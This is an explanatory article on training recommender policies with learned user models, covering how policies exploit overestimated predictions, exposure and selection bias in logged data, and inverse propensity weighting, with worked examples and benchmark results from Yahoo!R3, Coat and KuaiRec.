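# Correcting exposure bias in the user models that recommender policies are trained on

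## How a recommender is trained on a model of its users

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a person from a catalogue too large to browse, such as the next video in a feed, a row of products, or the next song. Many recommenders treat each pick as a separate prediction problem, even though what people see now changes what they want next. Researchers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over a whole series of actions.

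*CIRS* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) argues that training a recommender online, by trial and error on real users, takes too long and that a half-trained recommender annoys them. *SimRec* (2026) adds that real users cannot supply as much feedback as reinforcement learning needs. So developers use the records of an existing service to fit a model that predicts how users respond, then let the new recommender practise on that model. *Beyond Static LLM Policies* (2025) calls this method by its usual name, model-based offline reinforcement learning.

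The weak point is the records, which cover little beyond what earlier recommenders showed. The model has to estimate how users would respond to other items, and a recommender trained to score well on the model will shift toward items for which those estimates are too high.

### From logs to a policy

Training starts with *logged data*. Each row holds a user, an item, a time and a response, such as a click, a star rating or the fraction of a video watched. An earlier recommender chose the items. The literature calls it the *logging policy*, although a real log often mixes the choices of several systems. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the log doesn't show how the same person would have responded to a different item at the same moment. Nobody can collect that response later, because showing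 the first item has already changed the person's situation.

Most user-item pairs never occur in the log. The training log of KuaiRand, a benchmark set of short-video viewing records, covers 27,285 users and 7,551 videos. *DARLR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives its density as 0.697 per cent, or about 53 videos per user. The training log of KuaiRec, a similar set from the Kuaishou video app, is unusually dense at 16 per cent.

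A *user model* is fitted to logged data and predicts how a user will respond to an item. The log is like a table with a row for every user and a column for every item, with nearly all the cells blank. The fitted model predicts a response for every cell, including the blank ones. Much of this literature uses DeepFM, a neural network that combines features of the user with features of the item. Newer user models are language models. Li, Xu and colleagues fitted one with eight billion parameters to viewing histories, and it outputs likes, shares, favourites, dislikes and comments.

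Papers also call the user model a simulator, an environment model or a world model. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that in reinforcement learning, the last term often means a learned rule for how the situation changes plus a learned predictor of reward. For recommenders, the reward predictor matters most, since the item shown and the user's response to it almost completely determine the next situation.

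The remaining vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. The *state* summarises what the system knows about the user, usually the latest items and the user's responses to them. An *action* is recommending an item, and the *reward* is a number measuring how much the user liked it. The *policy* is the rule for choosing the next item given the state; in practice it is a neural network that assigns a probability to each item. Training adjusts this network to raise the expected *return*, which is the sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over a session, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less.

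Gao and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop. Developers fit the user model to the log, train the policy on the rewards that the user model predicts, then deploy the policy to real users and add the results to the log, which makes the new policy a logging policy too. The user model usually stays frozen while the policy trains, so real users' responses can't correct it during that step.

### One simulated session

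For example, a video app might use the fraction of a video that the user watches as the reward, with γ set to 0.9. The numbers that follow are invented.

The program draws a user from the log, say someone who recently watched two cooking videos nearly to the end. That history, turned into a vector of numbers, is the first state. The policy assigns its probabilities and draws a baking video. The user model predicts the user's response as 0.8, without anyone watching the video. The program appends the pair (baking video, 0.8) to the history, which gives the second state. The policy then draws a football clip, the user model predicts 0.3, and the program appends that pair too. In the third round, the policy draws a pottery video and the prediction is 0.9.

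If the session stops there, the total reward is 2.0 and the discounted return is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.81 × 0.9, or about 1.80. The learning algorithm then raises the network's probabilities for choices that led to a higher return than expected, lowers them for choices that led to a lower one, and starts another session. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100,000 recommendation steps to train their policy.

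Suppose the real person would have watched 0.8 of the first video, 0.3 of the second and 0.2 of the pottery. The real session would have been worth 1.3, but the policy has learned to show more pottery. The false 0.9 also stays in the history, so the policy makes its next pick for a person who appears to love pottery. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a research roadmap for recommenders built as agents, warns that small errors in simulated responses can compound in this way.

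Some systems don't simulate long sessions. In the language-model version by Li, Xu and colleagues, the policy proposes several items for the same history, the user model rates each from one to five, and training favours the items that score above the group's average. This allows several items to be compared for the same history, which logs don't. But if the user model overrates even one item, training pushes the policy toward it.

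Training a policy on a user model, even a flawed one, can work better than training it directly on the log. In *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested policies on a part of KuaiRec in which 1,411 users had watched practically all of 3,327 videos, so the true response to almost any recommendation is known. Each session ran for at most 30 rounds and ended early if the policy repeated a category too soon. Policies trained on a plain user model collected a total reward of 12.0 per session, compared with 4.7 for the best of four methods that learned directly from the log. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to the sparseness of the log, which contains few examples of, for instance, what makes people quit, whereas a user model can generate as many practice sessions as training needs.

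### The error that a policy can exploit

*Exploitable error* is the average amount by which the user model overrates the items chosen by a policy trained on it, measured as predicted reward minus true reward. In the session above, it is (0 + 0 + 0.7) / 3, or about 0.23. It depends on the policy as well as the user model, because the model's error about pottery counts only if the policy shows pottery.

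Gao and colleagues (2023) give an exact expression for the gap between a policy's return in simulation and its return from real users over whole sessions. When both returns are scaled to a per-step average, the simulated return minus the real one equals the average of a mismatch term over only the state-item pairs that the policy visits in simulation. The mismatch is the error in the immediate reward plus the effect of a wrong response on later rewards through the next state.

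Ordinary accuracy scores average over something else, namely the log. Four items are enough to show how far apart the two averages can be (the figures are again invented):

| Item | Responses in the log | True reward | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 500 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Football | 300 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| News | 195 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Opera | 5 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

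Over the 1,000 logged responses, Model A's predictions differ from the true reward by 0.017 on average, and Model B's by 0.10. But a policy that picks the highest predicted reward makes a worse choice using Model A. It shows opera, for which Model A predicts a reward of 0.75 but the true reward is 0.30, an exploitable error of 0.45. Using Model B, the policy shows cooking, the best option, whose true reward of 0.70 is slightly higher than predicted.

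If Model A had underrated opera instead, the error would have been harmless because opera was not worth choosing anyway, but underrating a good item leads the policy to pass it over. Zhang and colleagues describe how policy training prioritises overestimated items, which then disappoint real users, and tends to overlook underestimated ones. Overestimation is a particular concern because picking the highest of many noisy predictions tends to select ones that are too high.

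Model B still works because it keeps the items in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a learned model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. The paper proves that, when policies may change their rule from one time step to the next, such a reversal always exists unless the model ranks all policies correctly or all policies have equal value in either the model or reality. The theorem concerns errors in how the state changes. Skalse and colleagues proved a related result for reward functions in 2022, which is closer to the case of a user model. Under either result, a reversal may be tiny and training may never encounter it, so the size of the harm remains an empirical question.

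### Where the data are thin

Researchers usually expect the harm to be concentrated where the log has little data. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) state in *RENEW* that learned models are vulnerable to exploitation where data coverage is thin, though their experiments use mazes, puzzles and control tasks, with no human users to model. Zhang and colleagues claim that in recommenders, reward predictors are often wrong about interactions that are rare in the log.

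Their benchmark results give a rough idea of how much reward a policy loses by training on a plain user model. On KuaiRec, a policy trained on the true rewards collected 36.7 per session, against 12.0 for one trained on the plain model. On KuaiRand the figures were 14.4 and 10.9. These gaps measure lost true reward, not exploitable error itself. The comparison is also imperfect, because the plain-model figures match those published in 2023 and probably come from a somewhat different training setup. KuaiRand has the smaller gap even though its log is sparser, and sparsity alone would predict the reverse. That may mean little, since KuaiRand measures clicks and KuaiRec measures viewing time, and the "true" rewards on KuaiRand are partly filled in from a random sample.

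There is better evidence that sparse data is not the only problem. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model recommender on the scores of a frozen model fitted to Amazon shopping histories. In one setup, the number of different items that the recommender ranked first for any of its test users fell from 1,317 to 837 on beauty products and from 840 to 169 on sports goods. The scoring model can produce more varied rankings, since it put 3,407 different beauty items first when used directly. Much of the narrowing came from each item's average score across users. Rewarding the recommender with that average alone left only 32 beauty items in first place. The items that kept their first places were more popular than those that lost them, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that favors obscure items. The experiment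 shows that the recommendations became concentrated, but it doesn't measure exploitable error, because nobody knows how these shoppers would have responded to products they never encountered.

Li, Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the predicted reward rose during training while recommendation accuracy fell. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar divergence outside recommendation, in language-model agents that practised on a simulated user whose replies were too predictable.

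### Exposure, propensity and the question of correction

An *exposure* is one showing of an item to a user. Logging policies show some items far more often than others, and not at random. The resulting distortion is called *exposure bias*. *Propensity* is the probability that a user's response to an item ends up in the logged data. Suppose the old recommender showed a cooking video to one user in two and an opera video to one in 200. If the response is viewing time, which the app stores automatically, the propensities are 0.5 and 0.005. If the response is a star rating, which one viewer in ten leaves, they are 0.05 and 0.0005.

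A common correction weights each logged response by one divided by its propensity, so each opera response counts a hundred times as much as a cooking response. Whether this helps with the opera video in the table depends on where its five responses came from. If the old recommender showed opera mainly to opera lovers, the prediction of 0.75 for everybody else is biased, and a correction that accounts for the targeting can lower it. If the five were ordinary viewers who happened to be in the mood for opera, the log has too little evidence about opera but is not biased, and a larger weight increases the effect of that chance result.

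A policy that picks the highest prediction will show opera in either case. We therefore need to check whether each method that corrects the logged data removes exploitable error or moves it to *rarely exposed items*, whose estimates are noisy because they have few logged responses. This check requires true responses to the items that the policy chose, which an ordinary log seldom has.

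## Which biases in logged data a correction can remove

Weighting can't make up for having too few responses, as with the opera video. Whether it can correct for an unrepresentative set of viewers depends on what determined which responses were logged.

### Kinds of bias

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) surveyed more than 180 papers and found that researchers use terms such as "selection bias" for different problems. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2024) avoids much of this confusion by defining each bias according to what the propensity depends on.

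Under *popularity bias*, the propensity depends only on the item. All users are equally likely to respond to a given song, but some songs get far more responses than others. Under *positivity bias*, the propensity depends only on the response, and high ratings are more likely to enter the log because people rate what they like. Either bias can produce data that resembles the other. A few widely loved songs will collect most of the ratings if people rate mainly what they love, and the log will contain many high ratings if popular songs happen to be better.

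*Selection by the earlier recommender* also fills the log with high responses, because the logging policy shows people items it predicts they will like. The policy chooses each item before the response exists, so it can only use a prediction of that response, usually computed from the user's history. If the developers kept that history, the user model can take it into account.

A *hidden common cause* is a factor missing from the log that affects both whether a user sees an item and how the user responds to it. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) note in *Recommendations as Treatments* that a friend's recommendation can influence which items people rate without being recorded in the data. The recommendation might also make the person enjoy the item more.

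Many click logs store clicks but not showings, so a blank can mean that the user ignored the item or never saw it. A user model that treats every blank as a dislike learns the probability that an item is shown multiplied by the probability that a user who sees it clicks. Suppose a service shows a cooking video to half its users and an opera video to one in 200, and half the viewers of each would click. The model learns 0.25 for cooking and 0.0025 for opera. A policy trained on this model will avoid rarely shown items, so it won't exploit the model's errors on them, but it also won't find the good ones. Developers can prevent this by storing showings, or correct for it if they know how likely each showing was.

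Some biases change the response itself. Chen and colleagues describe conformity bias, in which people adjust their ratings toward those of others. A propensity weight changes how much a rating counts but not its value, so it does not correct conformity bias.

### What people rate when they choose for themselves

The best-known evidence comes from Yahoo!R3, a set of song ratings from Yahoo!'s internet radio service LaunchCast. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2006 survey in which listeners rated ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, and compares these ratings with the ones listeners had left of their own accord. Ratings of 5 make up 24.6 per cent of the ratings on songs that listeners chose themselves but only 2.6 per cent of those on randomly selected songs (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2020, *Keeping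 Dataset Biases out of the Simulation*). About 1,700 ratings occur in both sets and agree well, so the gap is probably not due to people scoring differently in a survey.

Nearly 65 per cent of the 5,400 listeners in the main analysis said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. Of these listeners, 94 per cent said they "very often" rate songs they love, 78 per cent songs they hate and 37 per cent songs that leave them neutral, which suggests that strong dislike also prompts ratings. The propensities that Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated from the data show a weaker version of the same pattern: about 0.18 for a rating of 5, 0.010 for a 2 and 0.012 for a 1.

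Some songs also have far more ratings than others. According to *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018), 36 per cent of users rated the most-rated song and 0.4 per cent rated the least-rated one.

Part of the gap in high ratings may come from the radio player, which used listeners' ratings to choose their songs. The source matters because selection by a player and selection by listeners can produce different kinds of missing data. Responses are *missing at random* if the probability of a particular pattern of missing responses depends only on the recorded responses, and *not missing at random* if it also depends on the unrecorded ones. Despite its name, missing at random allows heavy selection. For example, ratings are missing at random if a player chooses songs using only the listener's recorded ratings, but not if the listener skips the rating button after a dull song.

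If responses are missing at random, the probability of the whole log splits into two factors:

P(pattern of gaps | recorded responses) × P(recorded responses | θ)

The first factor doesn't contain θ, the parameters of the user model, so developers who choose θ to maximize the probability of the log can ignore how the gaps arose, provided that θ is unrelated to whatever governs the recording. If responses are not missing at random, this factorization fails and the procedure gives biased estimates. Marlin and colleagues caution that the difference in rating proportions doesn't by itself prove that the missing-at-random assumption is violated, but they consider it compelling together with the listeners' own answers.

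### When recording depends only on what the model sees

Suppose that every user has the same propensity pᵢ of rating song i, and that n users have rated it. Weighting each rating y by 1/pᵢ gives the average

Σ(y / pᵢ) / Σ(1 / pᵢ) = (Σy / pᵢ) / (n / pᵢ) = Σy / n

The weights cancel, leaving the ordinary average of the song's ratings. That average was already correct in expectation, because the users who rated the song are a random sample of all users. A model that fits a separate, unrestricted value for each song would therefore make the same predictions with or without weights.

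Weights start to matter when the model can't fit every item freely. Most user models include a penalty (called regularisation) that pulls uncertain predictions toward a typical value. If the penalty is λ(m − c)², where m is the prediction for an item and c the overall average, then the weighted squared error is smallest at

m = (Σy + λpᵢc) / (n + λpᵢ)

With weighting, the penalty in effect adds λpᵢ imaginary responses of average value to each item. Without weighting, it adds λ of them. The opera video has five responses averaging 0.75, and the overall average is 0.62, so adding five imaginary responses lowers its prediction to 0.69. If the responses are weighted using propensities of 0.5 for cooking and 0.005 for opera, λ has to double for cooking to still get five imaginary responses. Opera then gets only 0.05 of one, and its prediction returns to 0.75. The true value was 0.30, so weighting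 made this prediction worse, although it would have helped if the five viewers had been typical.

Sharing parameters also restricts what a model can fit. *Matrix factorisation*, a standard method, describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and computes each prediction from the user's list and the item's list. It can't fit all items perfectly, and the weights determine which items it fits well.

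Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, prove a general version of this for kernel ridge regression, a family of methods that ranges from straight-line fits to very flexible curves. As the data grow, the fit approaches the model's best approximation of the truth, where "best" depends on the weights. If the model can represent the truth exactly, all weightings lead to the same answer. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) likewise advises that in medical prediction, reweighting helps an over-constrained model, while a correctly specified one doesn't need it given enough data. But both results depend on having far more than five responses, and with so few, chance can still distort the fit.

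The same reasoning applies when recording depends on the user, as long as the model has the relevant information. For example, a service might have 100 chess players who would watch 0.9 of a chess video and 900 other users who would watch 0.2, for a true average of 0.27. If the old recommender showed the video to ten players and three others, the average in the log is 0.74. A user model that is given users' viewing histories can distinguish the two groups and predict 0.9 and 0.2 without any weights. A model that makes one prediction for everybody needs weights of 10 for the players and 300 for the others, which bring the average back to 0.27 but leave the 900 other users represented by only three people.

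Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the case where the chance of a rating being recorded depends only on the item, using the part of KuaiRec with nearly complete responses. They converted viewing times to star ratings and hid most of them, keeping more of the ratings for popular videos. Matrix factorisation predicted the hidden ratings about as well with popularity weights as without, which is consistent with the cancellation. Weights based on the rating made the predictions worse, since the selection had not depended on the rating.

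### When recording depends on the response

If 2,000 of 10,000 listeners would rate a song 5 and the other 8,000 would rate it 1, its true average is 1.8. With propensities of 0.18 for a 5 and 0.012 for a 1, close to the Yahoo!R3 estimates, the log would contain 360 fives and 96 ones, which average 4.16. Ten times as many listeners would produce the same average, and a more flexible model would only fit it more closely.

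Weighting by the song's overall propensity, 456 in 10,000, doesn't help because that weight is the same for every rating and cancels out of the average. The weight has to depend on the rating. Dividing the 360 logged fives by their propensity of 0.18, and the 96 logged ones by their propensity of 0.012, recovers the full 2,000 fives and 8,000 ones, whose average is 1.8.

This kind of bias can create exploitable error on items with plenty of data. A song that everyone would rate 3 keeps its correct average of 3, since all its ratings have the same propensity. The divisive song has a higher average in the log than this one, although its true average is lower. A policy that relied on the logged averages would pick the divisive song, which the user model overrates by 2.36 stars.

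An ordinary log can't provide the propensities, because it doesn't show how common each rating would be if everyone rated everything. Schnabel and colleagues therefore estimate them with the help of a small random sample. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (Gogolashvili, 2022) studies weighting when the proportions of the responses differ between the log and the population, but the logged cases with each response value are representative of the population's cases with that value. Kernel ridge regression then learns almost as if there had been no selection, provided the weights are correct. If no weight exceeds W times the average, the loss of accuracy is roughly that of having 1/W as much data. With incorrect weights, the regression generally converges to the wrong answer however much data it has.

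W is low for Yahoo!R3, at about 2, because even the rating least likely to enter the log (a 2) has about half the average propensity. Weights based on the song would reach 5.5 for the least-rated song. The theorem doesn't cover matrix factorisation, so these numbers are only a guide, but they suggest that correcting for the rating adds less noise here than correcting for the song.

The benchmark results point the same way. Huang and colleagues (2024) trained matrix factorisation on the self-chosen ratings and tested it on random songs:

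| Weights based on | Mean squared error on random songs |
|---|---|
| Nothing (unweighted) | 1.83 |
| The song | 1.94 |
| The rating | 0.99 |
| The song and the rating | 0.96 |

The large drop from 1.83 to 0.99 is a poor guide to how much a policy would gain. With the rating proportions that Huang and colleagues report for Yahoo!R3, the average rating in the random sample is about 1.8 stars. Predicting that average for every song and listener would give a mean squared error of about 1.1. Most of the improvement could therefore come from lowering all the predictions by the same amount, which doesn't change their order or the item that a policy picks. The rest could reflect better rankings, but mean squared error doesn't measure ranking.

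### When recording depends on something the log lacks

If the old recommender in the chess video example had identified the players from searches that nobody stored, the log would contain 13 responses from users who look alike. Any propensity computed from the recorded features would be 13 in 1,000 for everyone, so the weights would cancel and the average would stay at 0.74. Schnabel and colleagues show that the error caused by a wrong propensity depends on the ratio of the true value to the estimated one. Here each player's response would count 7.7 times as much as it should, and each other user's about a quarter as much as it should.

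Weights built from recorded features work only if those features account for every common cause of exposure and response. Among users with the same recorded features, who sees the item must be unrelated to how they would respond to it. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (Luo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) calls this assumption *unconfoundedness*. It can't be tested from the log, which lacks the responses of people who didn't see the item, but data from random exposure can reveal a violation. If the service showed the chess video to a random group of users, their average would be near 0.27 rather than 0.74.

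A hidden cause that raises both exposure and enjoyment leaves too many high responses in the log, and weights based on the response can correct some of this distortion. But the method of Schnabel and colleagues uses a single propensity for each rating value across the entire catalogue. A hidden cause may affect chess videos but not cooking videos, and the same weight would then undercorrect the chess ratings and overcorrect the cooking ratings. Some user models are designed to infer the hidden cause, which requires further assumptions.

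### Items that were never shown

Inverse weighting works because a response with propensity p enters the log a fraction p of the time and is weighted by 1/p when it does, so on average it counts once. If p is zero, the response never enters the log and there is nothing to weight. Schnabel and colleagues therefore assume that every user-item pair has a non-zero propensity.

A recommender that always shows its ten highest-scoring items breaks this assumption for the rest of the catalogue. If the service stores every response automatically, the pairs it shows have a propensity of one. All the weights then equal one, so the correction changes nothing.

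The user model predicts responses to items that nobody saw by extrapolating from the items' features, from similar items, or from the overall average. These predictions may be good, but the log has no responses to check them against, so reweighting it won't remove any errors that a recommender policy could exploit.

Luo and colleagues point out that the requirement of non-zero propensities can be tested from data, unlike unconfoundedness. Most users see a given item once or not at all, so developers have to test it on groups of users, for example by checking whether anyone without chess in their history ever saw a chess video. A fitted propensity model can hide propensities that are actually zero. Logistic regression, which Schnabel and colleagues use for one of their datasets, gives every user-item pair a positive propensity, even if the old recommender could never have shown that item to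 that user.

Showing items at random makes the propensities non-zero only for items that could be drawn. Marlin and colleagues took their 1,000 songs from those with at least 500 ratings on LaunchCast, so even the random part of Yahoo!R3 contains no responses to the service's most obscure songs.

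## Weighting responses by how likely they were to be recorded

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) weights each logged response by one divided by its propensity. Statisticians had long used it in surveys and medical studies before Schnabel and colleagues applied it to matrix factorisation. Developers can use the same weights to fit a user model before training a policy on it.

### Why the weights work

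Take a table of N user-item pairs. Write y for the true response, ŷ for the user model's prediction, and d for the error on one pair, usually (y − ŷ)². Ideally, developers would choose the model with the lowest average error over the whole table:

L = (1/N) Σ d

The log contains only some of the pairs. Let o be 1 if the log contains a pair's response and 0 if it doesn't, so that the propensity p is the probability that o = 1. A plain average over the log counts each pair in proportion to p, so it mostly measures the error on pairs with high propensities. The IPS loss divides by p to undo this:

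L_IPS = (1/N) Σ o × d / p

Developers can compute this sum because pairs outside the log have o = 0 and add nothing to it. The expected value of o is p, so each term has an expected value of p × d / p = d, and the whole sum has an expected value of L.

The proof holds even if recordings depend on each other, as when someone rates a whole album in one sitting, or if p depends on the response. But every p must be correct and above zero, and the predictions must not depend on which responses were recorded. A developer who tries many models on one log and keeps the one with the lowest weighted loss will tend to pick one whose loss is low partly by chance. L also counts every pair equally, whereas exploitable error counts only the pairs that a policy picks.

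Schnabel and colleagues checked the formula on MovieLens film ratings. They filled in the missing ratings with a model to get a complete table, then hid about 95 per cent of it, keeping high ratings more often than low ones. They then scored two deliberately faulty sets of predictions, having changed some true 1s to 5s in one and the same number of true 4s to 5s in the other.

| Predictions | True mean absolute error | Plain average over the log | IPS estimate |
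|---|---|---|---|
| Some 1s predicted as 5s | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Some 4s predicted as 5s | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The plain average ranks the two sets in the wrong order because the log contains few of the 1s that the first set gets wrong. If a policy recommended only films with a predicted 5, half of its choices under the first set would really be 1s, giving an exploitable error of two stars. Under the second set, the error would be half a star. The IPS estimates are this accurate partly because Schnabel and colleagues used the true propensities, which they had chosen themselves.

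### A worked example

Huang and colleagues (2020) made synthetic data to test SOFA, their simulator for training recommender policies. The data has 300 users and 300 items, or 90,000 pairs. They set the share of pairs with each rating and the probability that a pair with that rating would be logged. The last three columns follow from their figures.

| Rating | Share of all pairs | Recording probability | Expected number in the log | Weight | Weighted total |
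|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.526 | 0.029 | 1,373 | 34.5 | 47,340 |
| 2 | 0.242 | 0.021 | 457 | 47.6 | 21,780 |
| 3 | 0.144 | 0.035 | 454 | 28.6 | 12,960 |
| 4 | 0.062 | 0.161 | 898 | 6.2 | 5,580 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.577 | 1,350 | 1.7 | 2,340 |

The true mean rating is 1.82. Ratings of 5 make up under 3 per cent of the table but 30 per cent of the log, which raises the mean in the log to about 3.09. Multiplying each logged count by its weight recovers the number of pairs in the full table, and the mean returns to 1.82.

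This works on average over many logs. A single item has about 15 logged ratings, of which one or two are 2s, and each of those 2s stands for 48 users. One more or one fewer 2 changes that item's estimate a lot.

### Estimating the propensities

If a service draws items with known probabilities and stores every response, its developers can save those probabilities, called propensities, with the responses. When users decide what to rate, developers have to estimate the propensities. Schnabel and colleagues estimate them in two ways.

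*Naive Bayes* assumes that the propensity depends only on the rating. Bayes' rule then gives

P(recorded | rating r) = P(rating r | recorded) × P(recorded) / P(rating r)

We compute the two terms in the numerator, the share of logged ratings equal to r and the fraction of all pairs that are logged, from the log. The denominator is the share of ratings that would equal r if users rated everything, so estimating it requires some ratings of randomly selected items. In Yahoo!R3, for example, 5s are about 9.5 times as common among ratings of items users chose themselves as among ratings of randomly selected items, so a 5 is about 9.5 times as likely as the average rating to be logged.

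With these weights, the rating shares in the weighted log always match those in the random sample. If a random sample from the synthetic data had a mean of 2.0, the weighted mean would also be 2.0, not 1.82. So a plausible overall average is no evidence that the weights are right for any particular item.

The random sample is often small. Schnabel and colleagues set aside 5 per cent of Yahoo!R3's random ratings for this purpose. That is about 2,700 ratings, which should include about 70 ratings of 5. A count that small typically varies by about 12 per cent by chance, and the weight on every rating of 5 in the log varies with it.

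*Logistic regression* doesn't need a random sample. It predicts whether a pair is in the log from recorded facts about the user and the item:

p = σ(w·x + β + γ)

Here x lists the recorded facts, w gives their importance, and β and γ are offsets for the item and the user. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the sum into a probability. The drawback is that p can't depend on the response itself. If two similar shoppers look at the same coat and only the one who likes it leaves a rating, logistic regression assigns them the same propensity.

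### What a wrong propensity does

With an estimate p̂ in place of p, each pair's error counts p/p̂ times, as with the chess video. The expected loss then falls short of L by

(1/N) Σ d × (1 − p/p̂)

Underestimating a propensity does more damage than overestimating it. If p̂ is a tenth of the true value, the pair counts ten times as much as it should, whereas an overestimate can at worst remove the pair entirely. Schnabel and colleagues conclude that it may be better to overestimate small propensities, which also reduces noise.

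A wrong propensity can leave the average almost correct and still distort the ratings that matter most to a policy. Suppose a developer assumes that 4s and 5s in the synthetic data are equally likely to be logged. The log contains about 2,250 of the 7,920 pairs with these ratings, so each logged pair gets a weight of 3.5. The weighted mean is then 1.85, close to the true 1.82. But the weighted log contains about 4,760 ratings of 5, twice the true number, and too few 4s. A policy trained on the resulting user model would select items based on the high ratings, where the distortion is largest.

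In their MovieLens experiment, Schnabel and colleagues made the naive Bayes estimates worse by shrinking the random sample. Weighted matrix factorisation predicted ratings better than the unweighted version even with very poor estimates. Weighting by estimated propensities sometimes gave a more accurate measure of a model's error than weighting by the true ones. Statisticians know this effect from other fields, and it arises partly because the estimates adjust to the particular log that was drawn. But selection in this experiment depended only on the rating, as naive Bayes assumes, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when developers are wrong about the cause of selection.

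### Songs and coats

Most of the evidence on real people comes from two datasets that include ratings of randomly shown items. One is Yahoo!R3, which has more than 300,000 ratings of songs that 15,400 listeners chose themselves, and 54,000 ratings of songs picked at random.

Schnabel and colleagues collected the second dataset, Coat, from 290 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers browsed a simple web shop with 300 coats and looked for the one they most wanted to buy. Each then rated 24 of the coats they had explored and 16 coats picked at random. The logistic regression for Coat uses the worker's gender, age group, location and interest in fashion, the coat's type, colour and target gender, and whether the shop promoted the coat.

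IPS weights lowered the mean squared error of matrix factorisation on the random ratings from 1.891 to 0.989 on Yahoo!R3 and from 1.202 to 1.093 on Coat. A more complex method, which models the ratings together with which ones are missing, had higher errors than the weighted method on both datasets, at 2.175 and 1.214. The smaller gain on Coat may be due to weaker selection, since workers had to rate 24 coats and had less freedom to skip those they disliked.

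### Training a policy on the corrected model

These tests measure how accurate the predictions are, but more accurate predictions may not improve a policy. Huang and colleagues (2020) therefore trained policies on a weighted and an unweighted user model and compared the policies. They pointed out that researchers had judged simulators by how well they reproduced logged behaviour and had never directly checked the resulting policies.

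SOFA first fits a matrix factorisation model with IPS weights to predict every user's rating of every item. It estimates the propensities with naive Bayes on Yahoo!R3 and logistic regression on Coat. A simulated user then clicks on an item if its predicted rating is above 3 and the item is not a repeat, and otherwise skips it. The reward is 1 for a click and −2 for a skip.

Each session has ten turns, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The policy is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from showing each item next and usually picks the item with the highest estimate. Sessions start with an empty history, so the first pick is random. Huang and colleagues trained one DQN on the corrected user model and an identical one on a user model fitted without weighting the responses.

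They first compared the two user models with unbiased ratings:

| Data | Measure | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo!R3 | Mean squared error | 2.263 | 1.518 |
| Yahoo!R3 | Click accuracy | 0.761 | 0.889 |
| Coat | Mean squared error | 1.217 | 1.129 |
| Coat | Click accuracy | 0.830 | 0.827 |
| Synthetic | Mean squared error | 1.780 | 1.445 |
| Synthetic | Click accuracy | 0.856 | 0.901 |

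The corrected model has a much larger error on Yahoo!R3 than the 0.989 that Schnabel and colleagues reached with the same kind of weights. Huang and colleagues accepted some of this error on purpose. A model that can't distinguish good songs from bad ones gets its lowest squared error by predicting a typical rating for everything. Typical ratings on Yahoo!R3 are well below 3, so simulated users would skip almost every song and the policy would have nothing to learn from. Huang and colleagues therefore also looked for settings that roughly matched the real spread of ratings. The resulting model has a larger squared error than a constant prediction, whose error is about 1.1.

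Click accuracy is also hard to interpret. Only about 8 per cent of random ratings on Yahoo!R3 are above 3, so always predicting a skip would be right about 92 per cent of the time, more often than the corrected model. On Coat, click accuracy didn't improve.

Much of the improvement on Yahoo!R3 again seems to come from lower predictions overall, since uncorrected predictions cluster around 3 and corrected ones around 2. In SOFA, however, even lowering every prediction by the same amount can change a policy's choices, because of the cut-off at 3. If the user model predicts 3.2 for one song and 4.5 for another, both songs get a click, and the policy has no reason to prefer the second. If both predictions are one star lower, only the second song gets a click.

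### Two ways of testing the policies

To test the policies, Huang and colleagues built another simulator from the randomly exposed ratings. These ratings cover only ten songs per listener and 16 coats per shopper. Huang and colleagues dealt with the gaps in two ways:

- *Limiting the choice.* The policy may recommend only items that the user rated in the random sample. All responses are real, but the policy can't show most of the items it would normally choose.
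- *Completing the table.* Matrix factorisation, fitted to the random ratings, predicts the rest. The policy can choose any item, but most of the responses are predictions from sparse data.

During training, the policy on the uncorrected model consistently collected more clicks than the one on the corrected model. But the policy from the corrected model did better in three of the four tests: on Coat with both methods and on Yahoo!R3 with the completed table. It also did better on the synthetic data, where Huang and colleagues could use the true ratings.

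The higher click count during training is weak evidence of exploitation by itself, because the uncorrected model predicts more ratings above 3 and would give almost any policy more clicks. The test results are more informative, and suggest that correction led the policy to choose better items and that its simulated clicks were closer to the clicks it would really get.

In the fourth test, which limited the choice of songs on Yahoo!R3, the gap between the policies was not significant. Huang and colleagues suggest that the few available songs were too different from those the policies would normally recommend. The length of the sessions may be a simpler explanation. With ten turns and about ten songs per listener, any policy that avoids repeats will have played nearly all the songs by the end. Such policies differ mainly in song order, so their final click counts will be almost the same.

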